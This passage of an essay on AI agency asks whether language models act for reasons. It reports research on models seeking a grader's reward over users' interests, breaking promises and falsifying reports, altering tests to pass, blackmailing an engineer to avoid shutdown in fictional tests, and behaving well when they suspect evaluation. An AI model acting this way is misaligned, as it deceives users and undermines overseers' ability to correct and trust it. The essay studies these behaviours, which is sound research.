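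The mouse should therefore go right. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, going right gives it only a 0.30 chance of cheese, while going left gives it 0.70. A mouse that has learned about the ice should then set off to the left in order to end up on the right. It should also switch if someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead. A clockwork mouse that always runs to the right would not change direction in either case.

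These changes resemble those psychologists use with animals. Changing the ice alters an action's outcome, as in tests of Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. Moving the cheese alters the value of being in each square, which is closer to their desire criterion. But Kenton and colleagues let the mouse learn about a change through repeated trials, so a system with only stored values could pass if it kept learning. The outcome devaluation test is harder because it allows no such trials.

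The causal definition can also count a system and whatever made it as one agent. An existing thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning is an agent, but the learned policy generally isn't once training has ended. Similarly, if the wasps' routine of returning to their burrows stopped being useful, natural selection might change it over many generations, even if no individual wasp could.

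So we need to say which system is supposed to be acting for reasons. People who ask whether a language model is responsible for a lie usually mean the finished model, not the training that produced it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *agency from a causal perspective*, point out that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt, the text it receives before it responds. Suppose a model learns from its prompt that a tool which used to copy files now deletes them, and it stops using the tool to make copies. It has adapted to a change in what its action does without being retrained. So a finished model can show at least some of the sensitivity that Kenton and colleagues look for.

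### How fully models use their abilities

A system might have a goal and pursue it badly, either because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given:

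$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score its abilities allow} - \text{random score}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model that used its abilities fully would average 18 cm. If its towers average 17.1 cm, it has achieved 2.1 cm of the possible 3 cm gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.7. A less capable model could still score 1 if it used its abilities fully.

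The blocks were simulated, and the models could measure them any number of times, but each measurement contained some error. The researchers first tested how well each model could measure by asking it only to estimate one block's height. They then made measuring a step in a larger task that involved building a tower. All the models took fewer measurements per block in the larger task, and most built worse towers than they could have. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them.

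Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025 and found that they ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks. Models did slightly better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The results are also weak evidence about whether the models act for reasons. A bored employee who measures a shelf once instead of twice still measures it for a reason. The models may also have had competing aims, since developers often train them to give short answers and finish quickly. Persistence doesn't show whether a language model has a goal or a habit, just as it doesn't in a rat. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model that measures a block over and over may be stuck in a loop instead of trying hard.

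Success at a task also does not show that a system has the right goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals may still behave helpfully because doing so serves those goals. It therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behaviour.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

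A model trained by reinforcement learning may help its users because it aims to help them, or because helping earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. As long as the grader rewards helpful answers, both kinds of model behave the same way.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart that closely resembles the animal experiments. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, proceeded in three steps:

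1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents about a world in which the grader prefers one style of programming and users prefer another. In a second set of documents, the preferences were the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of a model on each set. The documents described what the grader and the users liked but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.
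3. They gave both copies programming tasks and counted how often each copy used each style.

If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write differently. For a given style, the measure is

$$P(\text{style} \mid \text{grader likes it, users don't}) - P(\text{style} \mid \text{users like it, grader doesn't})$$

A positive number means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. Telling a model only the grader's preference would not have worked, because the model might have inferred that users liked the same style and used it for their sake.

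To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The original model had already leaned that way, and this version had learned its new aim less thoroughly than the others.

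The researchers then studied copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four points during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the side the model took changed comparatively little from copy to copy, so the later copies had not just become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

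In another experiment, one set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| What the documents said | Early copy of o3 | Late copy of o3 |
|---|---|---|
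| Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

Both sets of documents made the early copy break fewer promises than before, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty at length. The difference between the two sets is therefore more informative than the result for either set alone. In a task where the copies could falsify a report, this difference was also much larger for the late copy than for the early one.

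The late copy had learned from documents what the grader rewards, and it changed its behaviour in a task that the documents hadn't shown it how to perform. Like a rat that passes the devaluation test, it used something it had learned elsewhere. It seems to have combined the new information with its situation, which a system with a fixed response to the task would not do.

But the researchers changed what earns the grader's approval, not how much the model wants that approval, so the experiment is closer to a test of the belief criterion than to devaluation. One could test the desire side with documents in which the grader's scores no longer affect anything. A model that seeks approval only to avoid retraining should then stop following the grader, while one that seeks approval for its own sake should continue. Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

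They also tested whether models that cheat do so from a narrow habit. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that led them to alter the tests their programs were supposed to pass. A model could learn this as a fixed trick, without taking the grader's preferences into account. But on one choice of programming style, one cheating model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before that training. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 before. Since the documents never mentioned cheating, the larger shifts suggest that both models had learned something more general than a trick, though the second had learned much less of it.

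These are the best results so far for the view that language models act for reasons in Butlin's sense. They cover only fairly short tasks, and the evidence that the tendency grows comes from a single training run. They also don't make the models look like good moral agents, since a copy of o3 that keeps its promise only when it thinks the grader rewards honesty is like a woman who helps a stranger only because her employer is watching.

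### Training with reasons and training with cases

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports a more hopeful result from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, a model reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The researchers wanted to know what kind of training would prevent such behaviour.

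Researchers first used about 10,000 training examples in which an AI system faced a temptation like those in three tests of bad behaviour and didn't give in. This lowered the average rate of bad behaviour in the tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the system also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training text lowered it to about 1%.

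The researchers then tried examples much less like the tests. In these, a *person* faced a dilemma and the model gave advice. These examples worked about as well as the largest set of explained refusals, with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model also did better in a broader check of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

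A person who understands why blackmail is wrong can apply that understanding to a case she has never seen. The trained models did something similar when they went from giving advice to resisting temptation. They may have learned to treat certain considerations as reasons, or they may have learned to imitate a thoughtful and decent character. Another result favours the second explanation. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have been enough.

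Changing the facts that make the act wrong could test whether a model responds to the reason itself. Suppose the engineer has told his wife about the affair and asked the model to forward the emails to their marriage counsellor. A model that cares about privacy and coercion should now be willing to send them, while one that has only learned that good characters leave such emails alone would probably refuse.

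Other evidence suggests that lessons of this kind often don't carry over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents that portrayed AI systems as either well or badly behaved. The badly behaved examples affected the model in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason through problems. In more realistic tests, the kind of document made little difference. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that learning also targeted harmful behaviour. The same researchers also found that training on cases close to a test carried over less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios much like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training,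 it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

If a model is honest only in situations like those it was trained on, its honesty looks more like a set of habits than a response to what makes lying wrong. But an agent may act for a reason in one situation even if it can't do so in another. Hurley thinks that the chimpanzee Sheba acted for a reason when choosing between numerals, although she couldn't do the same with real sweets. Similarly, a person may be scrupulously honest with her friends but cheat on her taxes.

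### Models that have read about reasons

When a person says she turned back because the shop was closed, her words are some evidence of why she turned back. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weaker evidence, because the model has learned from so much text in which people give reasons that it would probably produce plausible explanations whether or not it acted for those reasons.

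The same problem affects what models do. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude sometimes treated the blackmail test as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction might. In a related test, a model behaved much worse when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model that is continuing a familiar plot may blackmail someone without expecting the blackmail to achieve anything.

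Children also learn to give reasons by listening to adults, so the source of the skill can't be the whole problem. The difficulty is that a researcher can't easily tell when a model has gone beyond what it read. Researchers can address this as they do with animals, by creating a situation that the agent's history couldn't have prepared it for. For example, a model is unlikely to have read that an OpenAI grader prefers single quotation marks and OpenAI's leaders prefer double ones. If it acts appropriately on such an invented fact, it is probably not repeating a familiar pattern.

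### Reasons that a model doesn't mention

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may show why they act as they do, but it can also leave out what drives the behaviour. Some late copies of o3 wrote openly that they would break a promise because of how they expected to be graded. Yet in one set of tests by Højmark and colleagues, copies of o3 acted in ways aimed at the grader in 39 to 42% of cases but mentioned graders in only 30 to 32%.

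Højmark and colleagues also describe findings by Anthropic about reasoning that never appears in words. In about 5% of a sample of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers found internal signs that the model was taking account of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When they suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been affecting what it did.

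A model's false explanations of its own behaviour don't show that it has no reasons, because people also give false explanations without realising it. Researchers can test a model's explanation in a way they can't test a person's, by making two copies of the model, changing a single belief in one, and comparing what the copies do. If a model says that it refused a request in order to protect someone's privacy, they can find out whether it would still have refused if it hadn't believed privacy was at stake.

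### Models that suspect a test

Language models, unlike rats in a devaluation experiment, sometimes consider what the experimenter hopes to find. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into the inner workings of AI models, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly well behaved in Anthropic's tests, partly because it could detect that they were tests. Its near-zero rate of blackmail was also partly due to its training on similar scenarios. That rate is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do in an unfamiliar situation that it took to be real.

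Højmark and colleagues encountered the same problem when they told models what a grader wanted. One model wrote that it should do what users prefer because graders would reward that, so it chose the option that looked less like reward-seeking. They therefore used documents to change the models' beliefs before the test, instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt. They are unsure whether this will work with more capable models, which might notice that their beliefs have been altered.

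A model that behaves well because it suspects a test is still acting on a consideration, the possibility that someone is watching. Such suspicion makes it difficult to tell *which* reason a model acts for, but it is hardly evidence that the model acts for no reason. The suspicion matters most for praise, because one can't credit a model with honesty if it might be honest only when observed.

### Whose values they are

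If a model is honest even when it is sure that nobody is checking, and its honesty depends on whether a statement would mislead someone, there is a good case that it acts for a reason. One could still ask whether the honesty is its own, since a company put it there.

Formosa and colleagues think that the values of current systems are not their own. They compare these systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing. Developers impose values on a system through its training, and the system can't critically revise them.

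Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, gives a more precise argument about reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. Sripada imagines an agent whose reward function, which specifies what counts as success, gives 10 points for cheese and nothing for grapes. The agent may get grapes by accident or through ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it can only choose cheese. It also can't learn to prefer grapes, because the reward function is the standard for everything it learns. Sripada thinks that if the function rewarded something bad instead of cheese, the agent wouldn't be responsible for the bad things it did.

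Adding randomness would make such an agent less predictable but give it no more control. Giving it a second reward function for choosing the first would only raise the same problem for the second, much as Frankfurt's account did for higher-order desires. Teaching it moral reasoning wouldn't help either if its reward function favoured selfishness, because it could work out what morality requires without having any motive to do it.

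Sripada's argument fits a finished language model less well than the cheese-seeking agent. The reward function is part of the training process and doesn't fully determine what the model ends up aiming at. Højmark and colleagues started from the point that a model that aims to help and a model that aims to win approval can earn exactly the same rewards. Sripada also accepts that the argument would apply to humans if they turn out to be reinforcement learners. It would then be a reason to doubt that anyone is responsible, not a reason to treat artificial systems differently.

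The best argument that a system can be autonomous even if its developers gave it its values is that human values also come from outside, and can still be a person's own. To decide whether a value is a person's own, Christman asks whether she would be alienated from it if she reflected on how she came to have it. Unlike a dog, a language model can at least produce an answer to that question. It can describe how its developers trained it, raise objections to the values they chose, and say whether it accepts them.

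However, the same training probably shaped that answer. If developers train a model both to be honest and to say that it is glad to be honest, its approval counts for no more than that of the art collector whose surgeon made him happy with his craving. Christman rules out reflection under influences that guarantee its result. It is difficult to say what reflection without such influences would be for a model, since it has no point of view before training. The same is true of a newborn child, but she grows up among people who disagree with her parents, and can use what she learns from them to question her upbringing.

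Whether training undermines a model's autonomy may depend on the kind of training. Mele's condition counts against values instilled in ways that bypass a person's ability to assess them. A very early model has no such ability to bypass, but a capable one might. Giving a capable model arguments that it can examine and reject seems more like education, while adjusting it until it produces the right answers seems more like the surgeon's operation. Kutasov and colleagues' training on reasons falls in between, because the examples contain arguments but the training adjusts the model to produce them whether or not it finds them convincing.

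Another question is who would own the values. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. The models may only have been responding to the wording. But if the honest values belong to a character that the model plays, and the model can play a dishonest character just as well, it is unclear whether the model has those values at all, since playing a kind character doesn't make an actor kind.

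A researcher could test whether a model can revise its values by giving it good and bad arguments against one of them, then checking whether only the good ones change its behaviour in later tasks where it sees no sign of being graded. Even then, the change might not last. A woman who decides on Monday that she has been too harsh with her son can try to be gentler on Tuesday, but a model that keeps no record of Monday's conversation would start Tuesday with the values its developers gave it.
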